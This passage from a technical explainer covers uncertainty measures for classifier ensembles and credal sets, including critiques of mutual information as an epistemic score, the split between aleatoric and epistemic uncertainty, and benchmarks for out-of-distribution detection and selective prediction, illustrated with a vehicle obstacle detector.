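where |S| is the number of classes in the group. On input B, "obstacle" and "clear" each receive 0.05, and the remaining 0.90 goes to the pair. Since log₂ 2 = 1, the score is 0.90, again the width of the interval.

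The last two measures differ when there are more classes. For the three weather forecasters, the interval set gives masses of 0.1 to rain, 0.1 to sun, 0.2 to cloud, 0.1 to "rain or sun", 0.1 to "rain or cloud", 0 to "sun or cloud" and 0.4 to all three together. The generalized Hartley measure is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 × 1.585, or 0.83 bits. Maximum mean imprecision is 0.60, the width of the widest interval, which runs from 0.1 to 0.7 for rain.

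| Measure | Input A | Input B | Weather forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Label-wise variance | 0 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Entropy difference (bits) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Generalized Hartley (bits) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

All six are also zero on input C. The Wasserstein distance is the only one that ranks the weather forecasts above input B.

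Other measures compare the members in pairs. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence over all pairs is 1.27 bits on input B. If the two extreme members gave 0.001 and 0.999 instead of 0.05 and 0.95, it would rise to 3.31 bits, while mutual information would rise only from 0.48 to 0.66. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that this divergence has no upper limit, so one member's near-zero probability for one class can dominate the score. They describe a bounded version, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, that is more stable but less sensitive.

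### Conflict or ignorance

An uncertainty score has no true value to compare it with, so one way to judge it is to list properties it should have. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) does this for mutual information. One of its requirements is that epistemic uncertainty should be highest when every probability of an obstacle is equally likely, since a uniform distribution usually represents complete ignorance.

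Mutual information fails this test. For a uniform distribution over the probability of an obstacle, the entropy of the average is 1 bit and the average entropy is 0.72 bits, so mutual information, the supposedly epistemic part, is only 0.28 bits. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the weight is on a probability of 0 and half on a probability of 1, even though someone with that belief knows that the outcome is already determined. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

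The same thing happens in small ensembles. Removing the middle member on input B would raise mutual information from 0.48 to 0.71 bits but leave the interval unchanged. A credal set from 0 to 1 has width 1 whether the members are spread evenly or sit at the two ends, so interval width meets the requirement but cannot distinguish the two cases.

Another requirement is that epistemic uncertainty should stay the same when a distribution moves without changing its spread. Mutual information does not quite meet this requirement, since it is 0.039 bits for a uniform distribution between 0.30 and 0.70 and 0.043 bits for one between 0.45 and 0.85. This requirement is easier to dispute. If two ensemble members give an obstacle probabilities of 0.01 and 0.11, they differ by a factor of eleven, which matters more for most purposes than the difference between 0.45 and 0.55. Mutual information is about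 five times as large for the first pair (0.037 bits against 0.007).

Wimmer and colleagues also state that mutual information can fail to rise when a distribution spreads out around the same mean. That appears to be a mistake. Entropy is concave, so spreading the predictions lowers their average entropy while the entropy of the mean stays the same, and mutual information, the difference between the two, rises. Their example compares distributions with different means, 0.70 and 0.50.

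Their stronger objection is to treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Before any training, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both use the same scale and the total is the sum of the parts, aleatoric uncertainty must then be zero, even if the outcome is random. The total minus the epistemic part is therefore at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

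The experiments used ensembles of ten members and Laplace approximations, trained on growing shares of CIFAR-10 and of a handwritten-digit dataset. The aleatoric estimate should have approached its final value from below. In three of the four cases it started high and fell, so a lack of training data was measured as noise. When the images were reduced to 3 × 3 pixels, the aleatoric estimate rose, but the epistemic estimate generally stayed low even though accuracy fell sharply.

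The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depended on the method. Wimmer and colleagues trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. The Laplace approximation put almost all of the extra uncertainty in the epistemic part, while the deep ensemble raised both parts.

### Comparing the scores on the same predictions

Requirements like these do not show which score works best in practice, and most experiments change both the networks and the score at once. Wang and colleagues avoided this by computing all six measures from the same predictions. They used six families of models: deep ensembles, BatchEnsemble, Masksembles, packed ensembles, variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout. They trained each ten times per setting and ran 14 benchmarks on small photographs and images of lymph-node tissue and ships.

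The table gives averages over the six families for models trained on CIFAR-10. The first two columns are AUROCs for detecting house numbers and pictures of clothing. The last is the average accuracy on ordinary images as the system refuses more and more of the most uncertain ones.

| Measure | House numbers | Clothing | Accuracy with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.766 | 0.864 | 0.981 |
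| Label-wise variance | 0.769 | 0.847 | 0.982 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.817 | 0.873 | 0.982 |
| Entropy difference | 0.780 | 0.874 | 0.976 |
| Generalized Hartley | 0.830 | 0.880 | 0.982 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 0.804 | 0.863 | 0.982 |

The generalized Hartley measure, which uses credal sets, was best at detecting unfamiliar images. The Wasserstein distance, which uses distributions, ranked first in statistical tests on refusals, though by tiny margins. The choice of measure within a format often mattered more than the choice between credal sets and distributions.

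This affects how to read earlier claims for credal sets, such as the credal wrapper's improvement on house numbers, which came from comparing the entropy difference with mutual information. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the entropy difference again beats mutual information on house numbers, by 0.014, but the Wasserstein distance beats the entropy difference by 0.037. An experimenter could make either format look better by choosing which pair of measures to report.

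The entropy difference was the weakest score on most of the benchmarks, despite its popularity. One reason is that it can give intervals of different widths the same score. With two classes, an interval from 0.5 to 1 for the probability of one class and an interval from 0 to 1 both contain a distribution with an entropy of 1 bit and one with an entropy of zero. Both therefore score 1, although the second is twice as wide.

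The generalized Hartley measure is impractical with a thousand classes because it requires going through every subset of them, which no computer could do. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) introduced maximum mean imprecision partly for this reason. On four classification tasks, it matched the generalized Hartley measure at deciding which predictions to reject, and it has an upper bound that takes little computation even with many classes.

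### Matching the score to the loss

If no score is best for every task, the choice of score has to depend on the task. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, derive a different set of scores from each loss function. Total uncertainty is the learner's expected loss when it uses the averaged prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss that would remain if the learner were given the true probabilities before predicting. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two, which is the expected reduction in loss from learning the true probabilities.

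With the log-loss, this gives mutual information, and with the Brier score it gives label-wise variance. With the zero-one loss, which charges 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, the epistemic part is the average over members of

(probability of the member's top class) − (member's probability for the ensemble's top class)

On input B, the two classes have the same average probability. Suppose the system breaks the tie by predicting an obstacle. The member at 0.05 contributes 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and the others contribute nothing, so the score is 0.30. If the members had given 0.60, 0.80 and 0.99, the score would be zero, because all three favour the same class.

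For selective prediction, in which the system answers only when its uncertainty is low, the best uncertainty score is provably the total uncertainty under the tester's own loss. Suppose the system accepts three inputs one at a time, and a tester adds up the average loss after each acceptance. The loss on the first input counts fully in the first average, half in the second and a third in the last, for a total weight of 1.83. The second and third inputs have weights of 0.83 and 0.33. The sum is therefore smallest when the system accepts inputs in order of increasing expected loss, which is what total uncertainty measures.

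Inputs A and B should therefore get the same score in selective prediction, because the system's estimated chance of error is one half on both and refusing either one removes the same expected error. Hofman and colleagues point out that researchers nevertheless often use this task to evaluate measures of epistemic uncertainty. A measure may do worse on the task because it separates A from B.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs differs because the task has no loss on the prediction itself. Hofman and colleagues compared the three epistemic scores using ensembles of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC for detecting images of house numbers was 0.872 with the log-loss score (mutual information), 0.868 with the Brier score and 0.776 with the zero-one score. They conclude that mutual information is the best choice for this task, but they did not test the Wasserstein or generalized Hartley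 measures, which beat it in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

The ranking changed in active learning, where a system chooses which examples people should label next. The zero-one version needed the fewest labels to reach a given accuracy. It selects examples on which the members favour different classes, while the other two also respond to differences in confidence that don't change the predicted class.

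### More data or different data

Researchers usually separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty because more data can reduce the first but not the second. Many treat this difference as the definition. Young uses the hidden bit example to prove that this definition contradicts mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Of the two regions, region 0 contains all the training examples. Labels in region 0 are fair coin flips, and the label in region 1 equals the hidden bit J, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

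Any set of training labels is equally probable under J = 0 and J = 1, so Bayes' rule leaves the probability of J = 1 at 1/2. The prediction for region 1 is then 50/50, with a total uncertainty of 1 bit. Anyone who knew J would know the label, so the aleatoric part is zero and the mutual information is 1 bit. More training data from other regions would not change these values, but one labelled example from region 1 would reduce the uncertainty to zero.

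The measure attributes all of the uncertainty to the epistemic part, but more training data never reduces this uncertainty, so by definition it is not epistemic. If all uncertainty must be either epistemic or aleatoric, it must then be aleatoric, which contradicts the measure's value of zero for the aleatoric part.

Young argues that calling uncertainty "reducible", even if that only means reducible in principle, is incomplete until someone specifies which data would reduce it. He divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more examples from the same source would remove and a part that only examples from a different source would. An engineer can't tell from a single score which of the two is present, and they call for different actions. If the members of the vehicle's ensemble disagree about snowy roads because the training set has too few snowy frames, driving the same routes for another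 winter may help, but only if those routes get snow.

Young also replies that practice relies on the strict definition, even if few researchers would defend it. Some active-learning systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data. Researchers validate a new measure by showing that it falls as the training set grows, and at least one popular method has this fall built into its formula. Ordinary calibration tests would not expose the problem, because a forecast of 50% in region 1 is calibrated if J is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

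The example still holds with some noise. Suppose the label in region 1 equals J only 90% of the time. The mutual information is then 0.53 bits, and examples from region 0 still don't change it. One example from region 1 lowers it to 0.21 bits on average, and ten lower it to below 0.01.

Region 1 does not have to be entirely missing either. If one training example in 100,000 comes from there, then by Young's bound at least a quarter of the 0.53 bits remains, on average, after 78,000 examples. Real data sets are more likely to look like this, with some situations present but too rare to learn from.

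More data can increase the epistemic part. Suppose J and the label Y are independent fair bits, so knowing J doesn't help predict Y and all the uncertainty about Y is aleatoric. A sensor then reports whether J and Y are equal. The reading alone leaves Y at 50/50, but anyone who also knew J could now work out Y, so the full bit of uncertainty has become epistemic. Young found an increase in a more realistic setting, using Gaussian processes whose behaviour differed only outside the training region. The epistemic part rose by about a quarter as the training set grew from 2 to 32 examples.

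A definition based on knowing the true probabilities, like the test in *JUCAL*, avoids the contradiction because it counts the hidden bit as epistemic. *JUCAL* adds that epistemic uncertainty should shrink as training data accumulate, but this added claim fails. Young accepts that others had already questioned the link between ignorance and reducibility. He contributes a proof that the two standard formulations cannot both be right.

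The proof concerns the exact Bayesian mutual information. An estimate from a trained ensemble may miss the 1 bit entirely, since Young also shows that the ensemble's members can agree while the true mutual information stays high.

### Starting from a decision

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues propose giving up the two categories, arguing that researchers use each word for several different quantities. "Aleatoric" can refer to the spread of the training data, the spread of the test data, the average entropy of the members' predictions or the entropy that would remain after unlimited training. These quantities are equal only in special cases.

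They start instead from a decision. Let p be the current belief about an unknown outcome z, and let ℓ(a, z) be the loss from taking action a when the outcome is z. The uncertainty is the expected loss of the best action:

h(p) = min over a of E_p[ℓ(a, z)]

If the action is to guess a number and the loss is squared error, the best guess is the mean and h is the variance. If the action is to give a probability forecast and the loss is log-loss, h is the entropy. The loss therefore determines whether to use variance or entropy.

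For the vehicle, suppose that braking when there is no obstacle has a loss of 1 and driving into an obstacle has a loss of 100. If the probability of an obstacle is p, the expected loss is 1 − p for braking and 100p for driving on. On input B, the average p is 0.50, so the best action is to brake and the uncertainty is 0.50. If someone revealed which member was right, braking would still be best whichever member it was, with expected losses of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05. The average would still be 0.50, so the information would not reduce the expected loss, even though the mutual information is 0.48 bits. If the two mistakes had a loss of 1 each, the same information would lower the expected loss from 0.50 to 0.20.

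Bickford Smith and colleagues then define reducibility as the expected fall in h after the learner collects more data in a specified way:

expected reduction = h(current belief) − E[h(belief after the new data)]

The expectation is over the data that the collection method would produce. With unlimited data, the reduction is the reducible part and the rest is irreducible. In Young's example, with the log-loss, the reducible part is zero when the method samples from region 0 and 1 bit when it includes region 1. These values are consistent because each describes the uncertainty relative to a way of collecting data.

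From this point of view, mutual information is a forecast of how much uncertainty will disappear in the long run, and it can be a poor one. For a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the mutual information is 0.28 bits. If the coin is fair, the entropy of the next toss stays at 1 bit, so the true reduction is zero. If it has two heads, the true reduction is 1 bit. The forecast of 0.28 bits is right on average only if biases really are spread evenly.

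Bickford Smith and colleagues measured these errors in simple models that allow exact Bayesian inference. The errors were large with few observations and shrank as the number grew towards 1,000. They also re-examined earlier experiments with small training sets, including one by Wimmer and colleagues. In those experiments, assuming that all of the uncertainty would eventually disappear would have been more accurate than relying on mutual information.

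Even so, choosing examples by mutual information led to better active learning than choosing them by total entropy. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that mutual information is a better guide to what the model will learn about its parameters from the next observation than to what unlimited data would achieve. Active learning depends mostly on what the model learns from the next observation.

Their approach also has drawbacks. It requires a loss function, which can be hard to specify, and an estimate of what the new data will look like. That estimate usually has to come from the same model whose knowledge is in doubt. A model trained without snowy frames is unlikely to predict correctly how training on them would change its predictions. They recommend estimating the benefit of a limited amount of new data instead of the theoretical split, because errors in simulated data tend to grow as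 more of it is generated.

### Do the two estimates differ in practice?

If the standard formula separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, some inputs should score high on one and low on the other. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh checked this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) for twelve methods that produce second-order distributions, including deep ensembles, dropout, Laplace approximations and evidential networks. They measured the rank correlation between the two scores, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

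On ImageNet, the correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. The second score therefore adds little to the first for most images.

Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are rare in ImageNet, which gives the networks less experience with them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this effect by comparing the epistemic scores with how much human annotators disagreed about each image, and found a correlation of at most 0.45. The rest probably comes from the formula. Members can differ more when they are unsure than when they all give a class a probability close to 1. Abe and colleagues found that disagreement rises with the members' individual uncertainty, which fits this explanation.

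Aleatoric and epistemic estimates also did not clearly outperform each other at their intended tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) summarizes evidence that aleatoric estimates detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones, and that epistemic estimates predict annotator disagreement about as well as aleatoric ones. The paper concludes that no exact split is possible.

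Two other comparisons had similar results. In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022), ensembles separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty best, while Flipout, a form of variational inference, classed almost all uncertainty as aleatoric. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested the entropy formula and a method that predicts Gaussian noise in the network's scores, and found that neither separated the two kinds of uncertainty.

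The formula can also mistake ignorance for noise when none of the members can represent the truth. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that this kind of bias makes aleatoric estimates too high and epistemic estimates too low. Suppose a frame contains an obstacle exactly when one of two features is present but not both, and all four combinations are equally common. A model that only adds separate contributions from the two features can do no better than predict a probability of 0.50 for every frame. If every member is a model of this kind, they will all agree on 0.50, and the formula will report 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. But the labels contain no randomness, and a more flexible model would predict them perfectly.

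### The case for keeping the distinction

Defenders of separating ignorance from noise can still argue that the formula is at fault, not the idea. Mucsányi and colleagues found some support for this when they paired a single network's ordinary uncertainty with the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far the network's internal features for an image are from those for the training images. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.15. The Mahalanobis score was the best detector of distorted images and was unrelated to annotator disagreement.

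That success was narrow. The Mahalanobis detector was trained on the same kinds of distortion, at the same strength, used in the test, and its advantage vanished when the distortions were one level stronger. The low correlation shows that two scores can carry different information, but not that either is a dependable measure of ignorance in general.

Another defence of the distinction between ignorance and chance is that it depends on the model but is not arbitrary. Extra measurements can turn apparent chance into ignorance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the distinction is clear within one chosen model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also treats the distinction as dependent on the class of models, and still uses it. Gillis and Trappenberg call the distinction a modelling convention rather than a property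 of the data.

A convention can still be useful if it leads to better actions. Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge that knowing whether a prediction is uncertain because of a lack of data helps in choosing new data and judging how much a model could improve. On input A, the engineer might add a depth sensor that works in fog. On input B, a reasonable first step would be to label more frames like it. If the disagreement does not fall, the engineer may need another source of information. Two scores that rise and fall together would not help the engineer choose between these actions.

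The most direct way to get separate scores is to train them on separate evidence. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) does this with a model that first predicts concepts people can understand and then uses them to predict the label. Its epistemic score is the variance across an ensemble, and its aleatoric score comes from a part of the network that learns how ambiguous each concept is. The epistemic score was higher on wrong predictions than on right ones, while the aleatoric score was nearly the same on both. The aleatoric score tracked disagreement among human annotators, but only on data sets that recorded it. Most data sets have only one label per input, so few existing systems could learn a separate aleatoric score this way without new annotation.

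## Testing whether the measure flags unfamiliar inputs

No data set records the true amount of epistemic uncertainty. Even when many people label the same image, their answers do not show how much a model should have learned about the class probabilities from its training data.

*On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (Mortier, Bengs and colleagues, 2022) points out that most researchers judge uncertainty scores indirectly, by tasks such as spotting images from another data set or choosing which examples to label next. A score can do well on such a task for reasons that have little to do with epistemic uncertainty.

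### Telling two data sets apart

The most common test has four steps:

1. Train the model on one data set, such as CIFAR-10.
2. Compute the uncertainty score for test images from the same data set.
3. Compute it for images from a data set with different classes, such as house numbers.
4. Calculate the AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one.

Researchers call the shift near if the new classes resemble the familiar ones and far if they do not. The AUROC depends heavily on which kind of shift is tested, and Hofman and colleagues warn that it therefore reflects both the shift and the quality of the measure. Faulty test images can also distort the AUROC. Several collections that researchers used as unfamiliar inputs for ImageNet networks contained objects from ImageNet's own classes. For NINCO, a newer collection, researchers inspected all 5,879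 images to exclude such objects.

Even with clean images, a high AUROC can hide many misses. Suppose a detector gives these scores to 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar frames from the vehicle's camera:

| Score | Familiar frames | Unfamiliar frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 40 |

The AUROC is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94. If the vehicle can tolerate false alarms on at most 5% of familiar frames, the threshold has to be above 0.5, and the detector misses 60 of the 100 unfamiliar frames. Another detector might score 94 unfamiliar frames above every familiar frame and the other six below every familiar frame. Its AUROC would also be 0.94, but it would miss only those six.

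Lowering the first detector's threshold to 0.2 would catch every unfamiliar frame but also flag 10% of the familiar ones. If one frame in a thousand is unfamiliar, 100,000 frames would produce 100 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. The AUROC does not reflect this, because it does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

Real detectors have the same problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, using scores computed from one network's outputs at a time. Thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

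### Refusing the most uncertain inputs

An accuracy-rejection curve needs only ordinary labelled test images. The evaluator sorts them by uncertainty, removes the most uncertain 10%, then 20%, and so on, and records the accuracy on the remaining images each time. The area under the curve is the average accuracy over all rejection rates.

This area depends on the classifier as well as the score. If a classifier labels a fraction a of the images correctly, refusing at random leaves its accuracy unchanged, so the area is a. Refusing all the wrong answers first gives an area of a(1 − ln a). At 76% accuracy, the area is 0.76 with random refusals and 0.969 with perfect ones. At 80%, the figures are 0.80 and 0.979. An ensemble can beat a single network on this test just by making fewer mistakes.

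The area also gives a 90% refusal rate the same weight as a 5% rate, although few systems would be useful if they refused nine inputs out of ten. Since all the images are familiar, the curve provides no evidence about inputs like C.

### Damaging the images

Another test keeps the familiar classes but distorts the images, as Ovadia and colleagues did with blur and fog. The evaluator increases the distortion in steps and checks whether uncertainty rises as accuracy falls. The original labels still apply, so the evaluator can measure the network's errors on the distorted images.

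If blur raises the score of every image by the same amount, average uncertainty will rise as accuracy falls, even if the score does not separate the blurred images the network gets wrong from those it gets right. Drawing a separate accuracy-rejection curve for each level of distortion would reveal this failure.

Li and colleagues raise the more basic objection that flagging unfamiliar inputs conflicts with recognizing familiar objects whose appearance has changed. Engineers want a network to recognize a slightly blurred car as a car, so they choose architectures and training methods that keep its prediction the same. The better they succeed, the harder it is to detect the blur from the prediction. The conflict also arises with outlier exposure, a method that trains a network to give equal probabilities to all classes on a collection of unrelated images. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10,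 it improved the detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed.

### Calibration tests for sets of classifiers

Mortier and colleagues proposed a more direct test of credal sets, which uses no unfamiliar data. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would be calibrated. So if no weighted average of the ensemble members is calibrated, none of those averages can be the truth. The test works as follows:

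1. Choose random weights for the members and draw artificial labels from the resulting average prediction.
2. Measure the calibration error of that prediction on those labels. Repeat both steps, for example 100 times, to see how large the error can be by chance when the prediction is correct.
3. Search for the weights that give the lowest calibration error on the real labels.
4. Reject the set if this error is larger than, say, 95% of the simulated ones.

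Mortier and colleagues applied the test to ten-member deep ensembles in ten combinations of data set and architecture. They rejected one of the ten ensembles when they tested only the probability of the predicted class, and six when they tested the probabilities of all classes. They rejected nine out of ten single networks with both versions of the test.

A network can pass the weaker version and still make poor predictions. One dropout network passed it on CIFAR-10 with an accuracy of only 30%. A deep ensemble with the same architecture also passed, but the ordinary average of its members, which is what a user would normally get, had a calibration error of 0.168. Averaging the members with the best weights gave a well-calibrated prediction from the same set, with an error of 0.015, but lowered the accuracy from 83% to 76%.

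The test also uses the same weights for every input, so it can reject a good set. Suppose obstacles appear in 20% of daytime frames and 60% of night-time frames. One member predicts 0.2 by day and 0.9 at night, and the other predicts 0.5 and 0.6. The first is right by day and the second at night, but no fixed mixture of the two is right at both times.

In *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations*, Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) let the mixture weights vary with the input. They train a neural network on separate data to choose the weights, using a loss that combines a proper scoring rule with a penalty for calibration error. As before, they compare the error of the resulting mixture with errors on artificial labels. In simulations, the old test rejected correct sets less often than its stated error rate allowed, so it was too lenient. The new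 test was closer to the stated rate, though sometimes above it. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the results depended strongly on the formula for calibration error.

Jürgens and colleagues stress that a set can pass the test without containing the true probability. If the true probability of an obstacle is 0.1 by day and 0.9 at night, and the two are equally common, a model that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated even though it never predicts the true probability. A set that includes every possible distribution also passes, so a result means little unless the evaluator also reports the set's size. Neither version of the test covers input C, because the labels come from familiar data.

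When many people have labelled each image, an evaluator can check directly whether the credal set contains the distribution of their labels, as Löhr and colleagues did. *probly* does this for microscope images of mouse bone, which have about 15 labels each. The credal wrapper's intervals contained the annotators' distribution for only 3% of those images. On MRI scans, the wrapper's intervals contained it for 23% of images and relative-likelihood sets for 83%. But the relative-likelihood sets were much wider, averaging 0.67 compared with 0.13 for the wrapper, and the MRI collection has only 310 images.

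### The *probly* benchmark

The *probly* team also benchmarked more than twenty methods with two of these protocols. The main experiment uses a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and averages three runs. The near-shift datasets are NINCO and SSB-hard, a collection of classes easily confused with ImageNet's. The far-shift datasets contain photographs of textures and of plant and animal species. The table gives the area under the accuracy-rejection curve and the AUROCs for the two kinds of shift.

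| Method | Refusals | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Credal Bayesian deep learning | 0.934 | 0.800 | 0.823 |
| Relative likelihood | 0.927 | 0.806 | 0.827 |
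| Decalibration | 0.860 | 0.644 | 0.678 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior network (evidential) | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

Only six methods did better than the single network at refusals, and the best of them, the deep ensemble, was ahead by just 0.008. For far shifts, the single network came tenth, behind the deep ensemble and most of the credal methods. The evidential methods did worse than the single network on both tasks.

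The rankings differ because refusals depend on total uncertainty about familiar images, while detection uses epistemic uncertainty and favours scores that respond strongly to a change in the data. The Laplace approximation, for example, was worse than the single network at refusals but better at detection.

The credal wrapper gives the clearest comparison because it reuses the deep ensemble's ten trained networks, so any differences come entirely from how each method combines and scores the same outputs. The wrapper scored 0.017 higher than the ensemble on near shifts and 0.008 higher on far shifts, but 0.005 lower on refusals.

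The choice of measure can matter even more. With mutual information, the deep ensemble scores 0.717 on SSB-hard and 0.849 on NINCO, and its near score is the average of the two. With the Brier-based measure, the scores fall to 0.705 and 0.787, and their average of 0.746 is lower than the single network's 0.777. Wang and colleagues also found large differences when they compared six measures on the same predictions.

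The ImageNet result may understate how much deep ensembles can help, because all ten members started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through randomness in the later training. On CIFAR-10, where the members started from separate random weights, the ensemble raised the AUROC for near shifts from 0.872 to 0.901. On ImageNet, the gain was only 0.006, less than the 0.011 from temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number.

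The *probly* team recommends deep ensembles to users who want one method for every task, and deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) to those who can use only one network. DDU measures how typical an input's internal features are of the training data. The DDU recommendation needs qualifying because the method scored 0.798 on far shifts but only 0.681 on near ones, where it was well below the plain single network.

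The benchmark also covers active learning, where epistemic uncertainty should be especially useful. On a synthetic data set with five classes, test accuracy averaged over the labelling rounds was 0.875 when the system chose examples at random, but 0.783 when it chose them by a deep ensemble's epistemic uncertainty. A single network reached 0.890 by choosing examples whose two most probable classes were nearly tied. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble did better than the single network, but mostly because it was already a better classifier.

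### Is uncertainty the right thing to measure?

Li and colleagues argue that changing the method or benchmark would not fix the underlying problem. A network trained to tell trucks from cars learns features that separate the two. If a dog shares some of the truck features, the network may confidently label it a truck, because nothing in its training required it to learn how dogs differ from vehicles. Its uncertainty is about which known label fits best, not whether the input comes from another distribution, so it can be low for an unfamiliar input or high for a familiar one.

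A network can be uncertain about a familiar image. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is correct, and networks were more uncertain about these photographs than about other ImageNet images. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty to distinguish these photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

A network can also give a confident answer for an unfamiliar image. Scores based on the networks' outputs could not separate photographs of striped textures from ordinary ImageNet images. Using internal features instead of outputs did not solve the problem. A ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of test images correctly, but its features for dogs, which were not in its training data, almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. A detector based on distance between features had an AUROC of 0.537 for dogs, barely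 better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

#### The argument from more data

Li and colleagues also object to using epistemic uncertainty in particular to flag unfamiliar inputs. A Bayesian model's posterior narrows as the model is trained on more data of the familiar kind. With unlimited data, they argue, no uncertainty about the parameters remains, so epistemic uncertainty disappears for every input, including unfamiliar ones. Low epistemic uncertainty therefore cannot show that an input is familiar.

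They illustrated this with a last-layer Laplace approximation that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks using features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. As they added training data, the approximation's ability to detect unfamiliar inputs declined towards that of a single network.

The argument is strongest against a fixed threshold. One example is the model y = wx, with a prior variance of 1 for w and a noise variance of 1. After n observations at x = 1, the epistemic variance of the prediction is 1/(n + 1) at x = 1 and 100/(n + 1) at x = 10. A threshold of 1 flags x = 10 after nine observations, when the variance is 10, but not after 999, when it is 0.1. The variance at x = 10 is always 100 times the variance at x = 1, so the ranking of the two inputs does not change. Because the AUROC depends only on the ranking, shrinking uncertainty does not by itself lower it.

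The posterior narrows everywhere only if familiar data determine the model's predictions everywhere. In Young's example, a hidden bit decides the labels in an unseen region, so familiar data never determine the predictions there. A linear last layer on fixed features is much more constrained. Li and colleagues extend their conclusion to deep ensembles, but their last-layer experiment does not show how quickly an ensemble's disagreement would shrink.

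#### Likely error instead of novelty

A defender of uncertainty scores can reply that a safety system mainly needs to detect when its answer is likely to be wrong. On this view, the system should flag a photograph that shows several objects, even though such photographs are familiar.

Accepting an unfamiliar input can also be harmless. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on a different collection of sentence pairs called SNLI. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs, it accepted more than 95% of the SNLI pairs. But the task is the same in SNLI, so BART may have answered many of them correctly. Li and colleagues say that many applications need models that cope with mild changes, and that merely detecting such changes is often the wrong goal.

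This reply does not help with new classes. A classifier with no label for dogs is wrong about every dog, so a measure that reports high confidence when the classifier labels a dog "truck" misses both an unfamiliar input and an error. The same is true of input C. Counting only errors removes some of the failures that Li and colleagues report, but not those on new classes.

### How to judge a claimed detector

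A buyer or reviewer can combine these tests into one procedure:

1. Define a miss. For most systems, it is a wrong answer that passes without an alarm. If the system also has to report new objects that it handles correctly, every unfamiliar input that passes is a miss.

2. Require simple baselines. These should include the highest class probability and the entropy of a single network, with and without temperature scaling, and a larger single network with the same accuracy as the ensemble. For an ensemble, ask for several measures computed from the same predictions.

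3. Test different shifts and report each one separately. Include distorted images of familiar classes, new classes that resemble the familiar ones, and new classes that do not. Add difficult familiar inputs, such as foggy frames, to measure false alarms. Someone should check that the supposedly new images contain no familiar objects.

4. Keep the test shifts out of development. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for anything else, which they illustrated with cups and skyscrapers. It correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

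5. Set the threshold on separate familiar data, using a false-alarm rate that the application can tolerate. A vehicle that checks ten frames a second checks 36,000 an hour, so one false alarm an hour means a rate of 1 in 36,000. Keep this threshold fixed and report the share of misses for each shift, alongside the AUROC.

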